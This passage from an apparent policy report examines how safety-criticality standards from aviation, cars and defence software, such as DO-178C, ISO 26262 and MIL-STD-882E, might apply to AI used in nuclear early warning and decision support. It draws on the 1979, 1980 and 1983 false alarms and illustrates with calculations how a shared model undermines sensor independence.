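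Time pressure makes this more likely. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), its executive director, Daryl Kimball, warns that the speed AI makes possible may endanger human oversight of key decisions and the plans that support them. The association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that commanders under pressure may receive menus of algorithm-generated options. A commander who chooses freely from such a menu has acted with intent in the Air Force's sense, but may never learn what the algorithm left out.

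The testing argument is also weaker outside the weapon system. Officials cannot observe a belief, but they can check some of the conditions for forming a good one. They can record how long a person had to decide, confirm that a second source was independent of the first, and plant false recommendations in exercises to see how often staff reject them. These checks are imperfect, since someone can leave a report open for ten minutes without reading it, but they let officials test more than the final action. It seems reasonable to keep the narrow definition for weapon software, where it works well, and to require more of the people and procedures that lead to the order, because a valid action at the end does not prove that humans controlled the decision.

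### Attempts to define meaningful human control

The most common alternative, keeping a human "in the loop", requires little more than the Air Force's definition. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the Defense Department in 2012 applied the term to weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated action, but the system can begin without that person's input. In prearming, a human on the loop would be the opt-out design that the Air Force tells designers to avoid. Requiring a human in the loop would rule out that design, but an operator could still meet the requirement by approving a target without reviewing it.

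Fuller definitions come mostly from the talks that states have held since 2014 on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Su and colleagues, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for significant human control over a weapon's "critical functions". The Red Cross used the term to mean selecting and attacking targets, which differs from the Air Force's usage.

A 2024 United Nations report on the states' views added detail. It called for people to have sufficient information about the weapon's capabilities and the circumstances of its use. Operators should also be able to:

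- exercise judgement;
- limit the types of task and target, as well as the duration, area and scale of use;
- change the objectives or the mission;
- interrupt or deactivate the system.

The list was not written for nuclear weapons and fits them only in part. The Air Force's single-action withdrawal lets an operator interrupt, but only until launch or release, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. The President, not the launch crew, has the authority to change the mission, so the abilities on the list would have to be spread over several people. The requirement for sufficient information matters most for advisory AI, but the Air Force's definition of intent has no counterpart to it.

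Replacing "control" with "judgement" still leaves the requirement unclear. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) describes a growing consensus that AI must never supplant human judgement in authorising or executing a nuclear launch. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, means more by this than having a person press a button. But the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Su and colleagues consider this a weaker requirement than the human in the loop that US policy promises for nuclear weapons. A commander can exercise judgement once, before sending out an autonomous weapon, and then have no part in its choice of target. A useful definition would therefore have to specify who exercises judgement, when and with what information.

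France's defence ethics committee wants clear chains of responsibility for command, control and execution, whatever functions an AI system performs. This would discourage officers from blaming a machine, and an officer who approved a recommendation without reading it would still be accountable for it. But accountability works largely through the prospect of consequences afterwards, which makes it a weak safeguard against nuclear war.

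Some governments reject the effort to define human control, or the principle itself. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia accepts human control as an important constraint but opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because the term has no clear definition in international law. According to Su and colleagues, officials from some non-nuclear states fear that insisting on human control could legitimise a human decision to use nuclear weapons. Those officials' objections led the United States to leave the principle out of a 2023 declaration on military AI that it wanted other states to support.

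Others want to move from principles to requirements that someone can check. In *AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Today, 2026), Darryl Scarborough argues that human launch authority will remain meaningful only if cooperative security agreements turn the broad political principle into operational safeguards. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, proposes a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental nuclear launch and notes that errors can spread undetected through complex systems even when people remain in the loop.

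A numerical limit would resemble the existing surety limits on inadvertent launch, and it would apply regardless of how many people had taken part in the launch. It is difficult to decide what counts as accidental. If the term excludes a launch ordered by a misinformed President, the limit does not cover the main danger from advisory AI. If it includes such a launch, someone has to estimate how often a leader would act on a false assessment, and there are no past launches of this kind to base a rate on.

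## Criticality levels and partitioning in aviation, cars and defence software

The US Air Force designates software as nuclear critical if it can affect a critical signal or block a safing command. The designation has no intermediate grades, although the Air Force varies how thoroughly reviewers check a program. Engineers who build airliners, cars and conventional weapons use graded schemes that start from the harm a failure could cause. Some of these schemes give high grades to software that only informs a person, so they are useful for thinking about advisory AI.

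### Grades based on harm

DO-178C is the standard that US and European authorities accept for airborne software. Before applying it, engineers study the whole aircraft and work out what would happen if each function failed or gave wrong results. The worst outcome that the software could contribute to sets its level:

- Level A: catastrophic, typically the loss of the aircraft with many deaths
- Level B: hazardous, such as serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board
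- Level C: major, such as some injuries or a heavy increase in the crew's workload
- Level D: minor, such as a routine change of flight plan
- Level E: no effect on safety

Higher levels require more evidence. A developer has to meet 71 objectives at Level A, 30 of them with independent verification, compared with 26 at Level D and none at Level E. At Level C, testers must run every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself. For a rule such as "sound the alarm if the wheels are up and the aircraft is low", three tests are enough, one with both conditions true and one with each condition false in turn. Like running every statement, testing each condition this way reveals little about a frozen neural network.

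Regulators expect a catastrophic failure to be less likely than about one in a billion per flight hour, but DO-178C gives no way to convert a software level such as Level A into a failure probability. The standard relies on the judgement that disciplined development leaves few dangerous errors.

A cockpit display can be Level A even if it moves no control surface. US guidance treats a false horizon on both pilots' main displays as catastrophic, because pilots flying in cloud may trust it and lose control. The display affects the aircraft only by influencing what the pilots believe. A missile-warning display affects nuclear weapons in much the same way, but the nuclear impact test excludes it because it handles no critical signal.

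The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, considers more than severity. Analysts rate each hazard on three scales:

- Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that are probably fatal or that the victim may not survive.
- Exposure runs from E1, for very rare driving situations, to E4, for situations that take up more than a tenth of driving time.
- Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99 per cent of drivers could avoid harm, to C3, where fewer than 90 per cent could.

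The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. The standard uses a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management (QM). A fault that turns the steering wheel by itself at motorway speed would probably rate S3, E4 and C3, which makes it ASIL D. If the fault could occur only in a manoeuvre that takes up less than 1 per cent of driving time (E2), it would be ASIL B.

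This calculation suits a product with millions of users better than it suits nuclear warning. Analysts who describe the dangerous situation as "a false alarm during a severe crisis" would rate exposure E1 and assign the warning software ASIL A, while those who describe it as "a false alarm at any time" would rate exposure E4 and assign ASIL D. Controllability is no easier to rate, because researchers can test hundreds of drivers in a simulator but cannot test a comparable number of presidents. Severity transfers best, although S3 does not distinguish one death from a hundred million.

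### The US defence scheme

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, issued in 2012, is the US military's general standard for system safety. For hardware, it combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. For software it replaces probability with control, on the grounds that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot come from historical data. Analysts put each function into one of five software control categories:

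- Autonomous software controls hardware that could cause harm, and nothing can reliably detect a problem and intervene in time.
- Semi-autonomous software also controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in. The category includes displays that require an operator to take a set action immediately, where an error or delay would let the mishap happen.
- Redundant fault tolerant software issues commands that someone or something else must complete. The category also covers information for critical decisions, provided that the system has several independent safeguards for each hazard.
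- Influential software produces information that an operator uses in making decisions, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid a mishap.
- Software with no safety impact neither controls hazardous hardware nor provides or carries safety-significant information.

A matrix then combines the category with severity to give a criticality index, where 1 is the most demanding:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
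|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose a learned classifier labels infrared tracks as "missile" or "not missile" and shows the label to a warning officer, but has no connection to any weapon. If analysts accept that a wrong label could contribute to a nuclear launch, the severity is catastrophic, a category that starts at a single death or a loss of $10 million.

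If the label is one of many inputs and nobody has to act on it, the classifier falls in the "influential" category and its index is 3. The programme must analyse its requirements and architecture and do in-depth safety testing. If officers use the label for a critical decision, and separate radar data and independent checks back it up, the classifier is "redundant fault tolerant" and its index is 2. The programme must then also analyse the detailed design. If the label requires an immediate, predetermined response and no independent check could catch an error in time, the "semi-autonomous" category fits best. The index is then 1, and the programme must analyse the code as well.

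The classifier is identical in all three cases. Its index depends on the safeguards around it and on how people use it, so the index can rise without any change to the software. For example, officers might gradually stop consulting the radar data because the classifier has always been right. Programme offices are supposed to watch for changes in users, interfaces and missions after a system enters service, but they can easily miss a slow change of habit.

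The wording of the influential category is also a problem. The category covers information "of a safety-related nature", but the standard defines "safety-related" as applying only to marginal and negligible harm. Information that could lead to a catastrophe is "safety-critical", a term used in the description of the redundant category. On a strict reading, a missile classifier could therefore never be merely influential, even though the matrix has a cell for influential software with catastrophic severity. The strict reading seems safer for nuclear warning.

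A more basic difficulty is that a "mishap" means an event that causes *unintentional* death or damage. A President misled by a false warning still intends the strike, so this definition leaves the same gap as the four surety standards. The Pentagon could close the gap by treating a launch based on a false assessment as unintentional, but the definition neither requires nor excludes that reading.

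MIL-STD-882E is stricter than the nuclear rules about software that only passes data along. Under the Air Force's impact test, a converter that handles an encrypted prearm signal has no safety impact. Under MIL-STD-882E, software that transports safety-significant data cannot be classed as "no safety impact", so the converter would need at least some safety testing.

A high index does not forbid anything, but if a programme leaves out the work required for index 1, its manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal acceptance of a high risk. According to the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), engineers who do all the work must still write requirements against the specific software causes of each hazard, because rigorous development gives only general confidence in the software. For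 the missile classifier, one such requirement might be that the display always shows the radar data beside the label.

MIL-STD-882 is still in its E edition. A catalogue lists the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), edition E with a first set of changes, as the current text, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited edition E in May. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that the changes dealt with harm to civilians and that a technical group found 62 gaps in the standard. If the Pentagon chose to keep the standard, the Air Force would prepare an edition F in stages. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, lists AI and machine learning among the planned subjects of edition F, which does not seem to have been published.

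### How partitioning works

If a Level D program shares a computer with a Level A program and could overwrite its memory, the Level D program would have to meet Level A too. Partitioning avoids this by limiting how programs can affect each other. The main aviation standard for partitioning, ARINC 653, specifies how an operating system should separate programs.

An aircraft computer might run two programs, one that displays the status of the weapons and a machine-learning adviser that checks for signs of equipment faults. An engineer could isolate them as follows.

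1. **Separate memory.** The engineer assigns each program its own region of memory. A hardware unit checks every read and write. If the adviser tries to write to an address in the display's region, the hardware blocks the attempt and alerts the operating system.
2. **Fixed time slots.** The engineer divides time into a repeating cycle of, say, 100 milliseconds, and gives the display the first 60 and the adviser the remaining 40. A timer enforces the boundary. If the adviser gets stuck in an endless loop, the operating system suspends it at the end of its slot and the display runs on schedule.
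3. **Controlled ports.** The programs can exchange data only through channels that the engineer defined before the system started. The adviser might have one outgoing port for a short fault message and no incoming port from the weapon controls. It cannot open another. The display also learns whether the latest message is too old to use.
4. **A planned response to faults.** A table tells the operating system what to do if a program breaks a rule, such as restarting that program alone.

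The Department of the Air Force already recommends this approach in paragraph 8.18 of DAFMAN 91-119, which calls for operating systems certifiable to ARINC 653 in aircraft monitoring and control systems, particularly for controls and displays. When software that must cancel critical signals or send safing commands uses a real-time operating system, the manual requires that system to conform to ARINC 653 or provide equivalent separation of memory.

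The manual also warns that the cores in a multicore processor usually share memory and a cache, a small store of recently used data, so one program can slow another down even when their time slots look separate. One solution is to put the programs on different single-core processors. The operating system is another weak point, because an error there could defeat every partition at once. The Air Force therefore accepts only products that have been on the market for at least five years.

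Constants must be stored in memory that programs can read but not change or execute. A frozen network's parameters are constants, so this memory protection would prevent a stray write from altering them while the system is running.

ISO 26262 calls a similar goal "freedom from interference", meaning that a failure in one element cannot spread to another and breach a safety requirement. Engineers consider failures that spread through memory, timing or the exchange of information. For exchanged information, they check for messages that are lost, late, repeated, out of order, corrupted or from the wrong sender. Counters, time limits and checksums can catch most of these faults.

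None of these checks can establish whether a message is true. Suppose the adviser processes data from a failing sensor and reports "no fault". It stays within its memory, finishes on time and sends a correctly formatted message through the permitted port. The partition delivers the message correctly, and the crew reads a false statement. The Air Force also requires software to validate data from equipment it has not certified, down to the level of individual bits, but this establishes only that each value is of a permitted kind, so a latitude of 48 degrees passes even if the target is elsewhere.

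Partitioning can sometimes keep out false information by controlling where data come from. The 1979 false alarm at NORAD began with a training tape, and a barrier between the training system and the live displays could have stopped it. That barrier would not block a false reading from a working sensor, such as sunlight on clouds registering as a rocket's exhaust, because the live system is supposed to accept data from that sensor.

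### Splitting a requirement between components

If a developer cannot bring a complex component up to ASIL D, ISO 26262 allows the safety requirement to be split between two components, which is called ASIL decomposition. A requirement at level D can become two at level B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the levels of the two parts always add up to the original level.

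Each of the two components must be able to meet the original safety requirement by itself, and they must be sufficiently independent. Independence is a stronger condition than freedom from interference because it requires both that a failure not spread from one component to the other and that no single cause defeat both. Separate partitions could stop failures from spreading between two neural networks, but the networks could still fail together because they were trained on the same simulated launches.

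Even a small overlap in errors greatly reduces the benefit of using two classifiers. Suppose that each is wrong once in 1,000 cases. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong about once in a million cases. If a tenth of each classifier's errors come from inputs that the other also gets wrong, both are wrong about once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often. Developers could reduce the overlap by using different sensors, training data and methods, but they would still have to measure it, and rare shared errors are the hardest to find in testing.

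Dual phenomenology also relies on independent channels, and a program that merges the infrared and radar feeds would weaken it. When a safety requirement in a car is split between two channels, the element that compares or combines them normally keeps the criticality level the requirement had before the split. The Air Force's rules similarly single out the software that merges a weapon's navigation sources.

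The split between D and QM is the most promising one for machine learning. The learned component needs only ordinary quality management because a conventional component has to meet the whole safety requirement. The split works only if a conventional component can do so.

### Runtime assurance and the missing fallback

Runtime assurance applies this split while a system is operating. A complex component normally controls the system, and a simple, verified monitor checks a safety property. If the property is about to fail, the monitor switches control to a simple backup. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an early version, the Simplex architecture, and ASTM F3269 sets out a form of runtime assurance for drones.

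For example, a monitor might keep a drone above a minimum height by switching from its learned autopilot to a backup. If the drone is descending at 50 metres per second and the backup takes one second to engage, the drone falls 50 metres during the delay. If the backup can then slow the descent by 10 metres per second every second, the drone falls another 125 metres before it levels out (50² divided by twice 10). The monitor must therefore switch to the backup at least 175 metres above the limit. It needs only the height and the rate of descent, so its designers don't have to understand the autopilot.

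This could work for some nuclear functions. If a learned component controlled the temperature in a storage building, a thermostat could take over at a set limit. A weapon also has a safe state that a safing command can put it in. The objections in the earlier rules would remain, but the designers would know what the backup should do.

A warning judgement has no obvious safe fallback. If a monitor finds the missile classifier unreliable and must replace its answer, falling back to "attack" could contribute to a launch against a country that has done nothing, while falling back to "no attack" could suppress a real warning. Reducing the risk of one error raises the risk of the other. Suppose two independent sensor chains each raise a false alarm in 1 case in 1,000 and miss 1 attack in 100. If the system reports an attack only when both chains detect one, false alarms fall to 1 in a million,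 but it misses about 2 per cent of attacks. If it reports an attack when either chain detects one, it misses only 1 attack in 10,000, but false alarms rise to about 1 in 500.

The monitor also has no simple property to check that would confirm an attack is real. It could check that a track moves like a rocket, that a second sensor also detects it, or that the input resembles the classifier's training data. These checks are worthwhile, but a realistic training exercise would pass the first and perhaps all three. To confirm an attack, the monitor would have to solve the same problem as the classifier.

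The most defensible fallback is probably to withdraw the classifier's label, tell officers it is unavailable, and return to the older rule-based program and the separate sensor data. This removes a doubtful claim without replacing it with another. However, officers who have relied on the label for years may be less prepared to work without it, and they would have to do so within minutes, so this fallback is not safe in the way that level flight is for a drone.

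A government can make "unconfirmed" a safer answer by keeping forces that would survive an attack, such as submarines at sea. Leaders who can still retaliate later lose less by waiting for better evidence. The fallback would then depend on force structure and policy, which a software monitor cannot provide.

### New guidance for AI

Aviation regulators have started to add rules for machine learning to these older methods. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), describes four levels based on the relationship between an AI system and its user:

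- Level 0: the system gathers or analyses information automatically, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions.
- Level 1: the system helps a person to obtain information, analyse it or decide.
- Level 2: the system takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight.
- Level 3: the system operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

These levels describe roles, so they complement a severity level. The missile classifier would be at Level 1. A system that fed its assessments directly into automated command workflows, as the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has proposed for space and missile threats, would be at Level 2 or 3, depending on how closely people supervised it.

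EASA published guidance for Levels 1 and 2 in March 2024. In June 2026 it released a proposed third issue of the guidance, open for comment until August, which adds Level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. EASA is also preparing formal rules. In November 2025 it opened a three-month consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, the first part of a two-stage proposal, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The specifications respond to the EU's AI Act, which exempts military systems, so they would not bind any nuclear force.

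Industry has been working on a joint standard for aircraft, numbered ARP6983 by the American body SAE and ED-324 by the European body EUROCAE. EASA's 2024 guidance listed this work as still in progress. According to the same guidance, aviation's high safety standards are leading some applicants to return to AI built from explicit rules and knowledge. Existing missile-warning programs are already mostly of this kind.

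In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles. It extends ISO 26262 to AI components and covers the data used to train and test them. It also builds on ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a camera works but the software mistakes a pale lorry for the sky. Such hazards are the closest the car standards come to the problem of a false warning, because they come from wrong interpretation. The remedy depends heavily on testing in realistic traffic and on reports from cars in service, but nuclear warning has no comparable supply of real cases.

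The US Army has adopted a scale much like EASA's. It divides Level 3 into decisions that a person can override (3A) and decisions that nobody can override (3B). Mutuel, of an Army aviation and missile safety office, expected requests to field systems up to 3A. The office was also revising its software safety regulation, including the criteria for how much control software has, because the existing requirements probably did not fit AI.

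EASA's most useful idea for nuclear command is that the amount of evidence should depend on how far people rely on a system. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may need no qualification. If people use the output in safety-related work without that verification, the developer must qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This principle would allow a model that predicts worn parts, provided that a conventional test always follows. A missile classifier whose label officers have only minutes to check would need far more evidence, even though neither component can send a critical signal. EASA adds that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, since operators may trust a system too much or too little.

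Safety engineers can look for the hazards that partitioning leaves with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Mutuel recommends this method, which covers hazards that occur without any component failing. Analysts consider four ways each control action could be unsafe: it is absent when needed, it is present when it should not be, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. For a warning message, these would be a missed attack, a false alarm, a true alert that arrives too late for leaders to confer, and an alert that stays on the screen after officers have ruled it out. Partitioning could prevent some delays, but analysts would have to look at sensors, training and procedures for the rest. Mutuel considers STPA a partial answer for AI systems whose uses are flexible or uncertain.

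## Whether early warning and decision support should count as critical

US nuclear weapon rules don't count missile warning as a critical function, yet an analyst using MIL-STD-882E could give warning software one of the highest grades. If warning is critical, the separation proposal would require a learned component that classifies missile tracks to meet a surety standard or be left out; otherwise, the component would be treated as ordinary advisory software. The same question applies to decision support, the software that combines warnings with other information and sets out options for leaders.

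### The case for including warning

The argument for inclusion has four premises:

1. Leaders may have to choose whether to launch before any warhead lands.
2. In that time, a false warning could persuade them to order a launch.
3. A launch ordered by mistake is as grave as one that nobody authorised.
4. Components that can cause equally grave harm should meet comparable standards.

How little time leaders have depends partly on where the missiles come from. Submarine-launched missiles would arrive soonest and could also destroy many of the sensors and command posts that leaders rely on, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by US senators Hart and Goldwater. Policy also affects how critical warning is. By the late 1970s, US war plans included an option to launch while under attack. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair believes that this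 weakened an older safeguard, which was to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already happened, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary. A government that firmly intended to wait for explosions on its own soil would have much less reason to treat warning as critical.

No false warning is known to have produced a launch order, so the second premise rests on judgement. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in the false alerts of June 1980, but the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two views are compatible, since forces can react prematurely without launching anything. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same errors could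 have led to something worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

The third premise is hard to dispute if gravity means the number of deaths. The fourth needs a limit, because many things can influence a President. Shanahan wants leaders to examine NC3 itself, ordinary military sensors, intelligence systems and even language models that staff use for mission analysis. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems. Examining all of these systems is sensible, but certifying them all to a weapon standard is not feasible, and calling everything critical would not help anyone set priorities.

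The critical category could be limited to components whose errors could reach leaders with too little time for anyone to find them. Experts at a 2025 workshop leaned this way, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). They worried more about AI outputs meant to support a rapid decision than about outputs that people could check without time pressure.

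### The case for leaving it out

Opponents of counting early warning as critical can argue from the purpose of surety. The U.S. Air Force has long described weapon safety design as protecting against premature detonation by controlling a weapon system's critical functions, and a warning system has no warhead to detonate. This argument describes the existing rules accurately, but it does not show that they should exclude warning systems.

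A better version of the argument is that warning is a different kind of task and needs its own rules. Hart and Goldwater asked officials whether one command should both assess an attack and manage the response. All of them thought the two jobs should stay separate, because they involve different considerations and both would be done under enormous pressure. This supports giving warning its own rules, but it doesn't show that those rules should be weaker.

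Opponents also argue that warning systems have to change quickly, as adversaries field new missiles and engineers discover new sources of error, and that certification would block useful improvements. Hart and Goldwater made a similar complaint about procurement, objecting that the military bought warning computers under the same procedures as payroll computers. A typical upgrade took five to seven years, so the equipment was usually obsolete before it entered service. NORAD's computer system, conceived in 1968, came online in 1979.

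GAO, Congress's auditor, tested this explanation in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) and found no evidence that the procurement rules had caused either the delays or the false alerts. Buying the system had taken the normal 34 months. Putting it into operation was taking about ten years instead of two and a half, because management was fragmented and NORAD had to use standard military computers that were too weak for the job. People can therefore blame slow rules for delays that have other causes. But GAO was examining procurement, and a requirement to re-verify software after every change could still slow improvements.

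The last premise is that people and second sensors check a warning before anyone uses weapons. Hart and Goldwater's figures show how many warnings these checks screen out. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine missile display conferences, the lowest level of consultation, after sensors detected something or somebody reconfigured them. They held another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, and none led to the missile attack conference that brings in the President.

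This is impressive, but it measures how well the filter handled mostly familiar events. Its ability to stop an unusual error depends on how independent the people and sensors are of whatever caused the error.

### What "informing" includes

France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022) promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. This promise, made in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, bears directly on this dispute.

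In ordinary English, "informing" a nuclear decision includes warning of an attack, and little information could matter more to that decision than whether an attack is under way. The document's structure supports this reading. A separate item commits the three states to keeping weapons safe, secure and under control, so as to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations. The promise about informing decisions would add little if it covered only the same matters.

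But the promise leaves governments a lot of room for interpretation. It does not define "critical", so officials could argue that one classifier's label is not critical if a radar can confirm it. They could also call the label a step in data processing and reserve the word "action" for the officer's assessment. "Involvement" might mean only that an officer reads the screen. The working paper does not mention AI or set a technical standard. The promise most naturally covers warning, but it leaves open how much human control warning needs.

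Agreements that include other states have been narrower in scope. The 2024 understanding between China and the United States covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not what informs that decision. Shanahan notes that an early draft of the US political declaration on military AI repeated the three states' wording, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

### Three false alarms

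On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, and the President's emergency command aircraft took off without him on board.

Press reports blamed a staff member for loading a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive considers this a distortion, because software was simulating an attack to test NORAD's new computers and the simulated data somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

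The alarm ended because the warning sensors were reporting no launches. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote in his memoirs that national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski learned this by telephone a minute before he intended to wake President Carter. The National Security Archive dates the call to the night of this alarm, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

**3 and 6 June 1980.** At about 2.25 a.m. Washington time, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. The Pentagon's display showed different numbers at different times, including 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

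The cause was a chip worth less than 50 cents in the equipment that assembled messages. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to test the lines, in the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. Officers recognised the error because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern and the command posts were seeing different things. The error came back on 6 June, when NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

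Senators Hart and Goldwater thought that the human part of the system had worked. Podvig (2023), who reconstructed the night minute by minute in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, is more critical. NORAD reported all clear at 2.28 and assessed the information as false at 2.40. The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless called a threat assessment conference at 2.49, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off two minutes later. The senators said the conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous and thinks the officers were following checklists that gave them no option to distrust the display. It took 33 minutes to end the alert, longer than some missiles would have needed to arrive.

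On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think sunlight probably caused the false alarm. The satellite, the sun and a missile base in Montana were in line, and high clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight towards the satellite. Designers had chosen the satellite's shallow viewing angle to keep natural background light out of the sensor, but this time the angle made the reflection much stronger.

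Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of validating the satellite's warnings, judged the alarm false because he did not think anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. His reasoning was sound for the attack he expected, but it would have led him to dismiss a small first strike and given him no reason to doubt a false alarm showing 500 missiles. Petrov was not the last safeguard, since several levels of command stood above him and Soviet leaders would probably have waited for nuclear explosions before launching. The next year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that the sun could not dazzle both satellites at once.

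### Which rules would have covered the faulty part

The rules did not exist in their present form at the time of these events, and American rules never applied to the Soviet satellite. Applying them anyway shows what each definition would include.

| Rule | November 1979 | June 1980 | September 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear weapon rules as written | No | No | No |
| The same rules, if an attack warning were a critical signal | Yes | Yes | Partly |
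| MIL-STD-882E, if a mistaken launch counts as a mishap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The three states' promise of human control | Yes, but already met | Yes, but already met | Yes, but already met |

The chip that failed in June 1980 is the clearest case for extending the weapon rules. It could alter a warning, and the command posts receiving the warning had no adequate way to detect the change. Under the Air Force's impact test, that would make the equipment critical. A natural counterpart to the design rule that no single component failure may launch or release a weapon would be that no single component failure may produce an attack warning.

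NORAD's repairs were much like what those rules would have required. It added an error-detecting code to its messages, along with programs that compared each outgoing message with the original data. It needed both, because if the chip had corrupted a message before the code was calculated, the code would have matched the corrupted message and the receiver would have accepted it. NORAD also changed the format of the filler message so a stray digit could no longer turn it into an attack warning. Before these changes, its staff could not see what they were sending to the other command posts.

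In 1979 the dangerous component was test software with a path into the live system. Rules covering any software that exchanges data with a critical warning program would have applied to it. The remedy was a separate test centre, which cost $16 million.

The 1983 alarm is a harder case because, as far as anyone knows, nothing broke. If warnings counted as critical signals, the satellite software that interpreted them would be critical too. Independent reviewers would then have checked the software against its requirements, but it might still have passed if no requirement covered sunlight reflecting off clouds near the equinox. A learned classifier is likely to fail in the same way, working as built but misreading an unusual scene. Listing warning as a critical function would therefore be enough only if the list also required evidence from real observations and a second view of the same event.

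People assessed the warning in all three events, so all three would have been consistent with the promise of human control, but that promise would not have required anyone to replace the chip.

### Two sensors and one model

Dual phenomenology, the pairing of infrared satellites with radars, is the best reason to think that no single warning component is critical, because the two types of sensor produce false alarms for different reasons. In 1960 a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and in October 1979 another radar registered a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. Neither object gives off the heat of a missile launch. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm from an infrared satellite, but it doesn't produce a rising object on radar.

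According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner's *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), the US early-warning system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected a possible threat. Yet in June 1980 bomber crews started their engines when no sensor had detected anything. The error arose after the sensor data had come together at NORAD, and requiring two sensor systems does not protect against a fault in a later stage that handles data from both.

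A machine-learning model that processed both feeds would be a shared component of this kind. Suppose that a satellite channel and a radar channel each give a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 events they assess. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm about the same event with probability

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or 1 in 1,000,000.

Now suppose that both channels rely on one model, and that in 1 of every 10,000 events the model makes an error that triggers both. The two channels can still fail together by coincidence in the remaining cases, so the joint probability is

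0.0001 + (0.9999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.000101, or about 1 in 9,900.

The chance of a double false alarm is about a hundred times as high as before, and nearly all of it comes from the shared model. If a warning centre assessed 2,500 events a year, close to the rate of routine conferences in 1979 and 1980, double false alarms would go from about one every 400 years to about one every four. These figures only illustrate the effect, since nobody has published the real error rates.

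The staff might not notice the change, because tests of either channel alone would show its false-alarm rate rising only from 10 in 10,000 to about 11. The model might even make the system seem safer. If it also cut each channel's separate false alarms by nine-tenths, total false alarms at the centre would fall from about five a year to fewer than one. But the double alarms, which are most likely to convince a President, would still come about every four years. Improving the separate channels cannot bring the joint rate below the rate at which the shared model causes false alarms in both.

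Two separate networks could have the same effect if developers built them from one base model.

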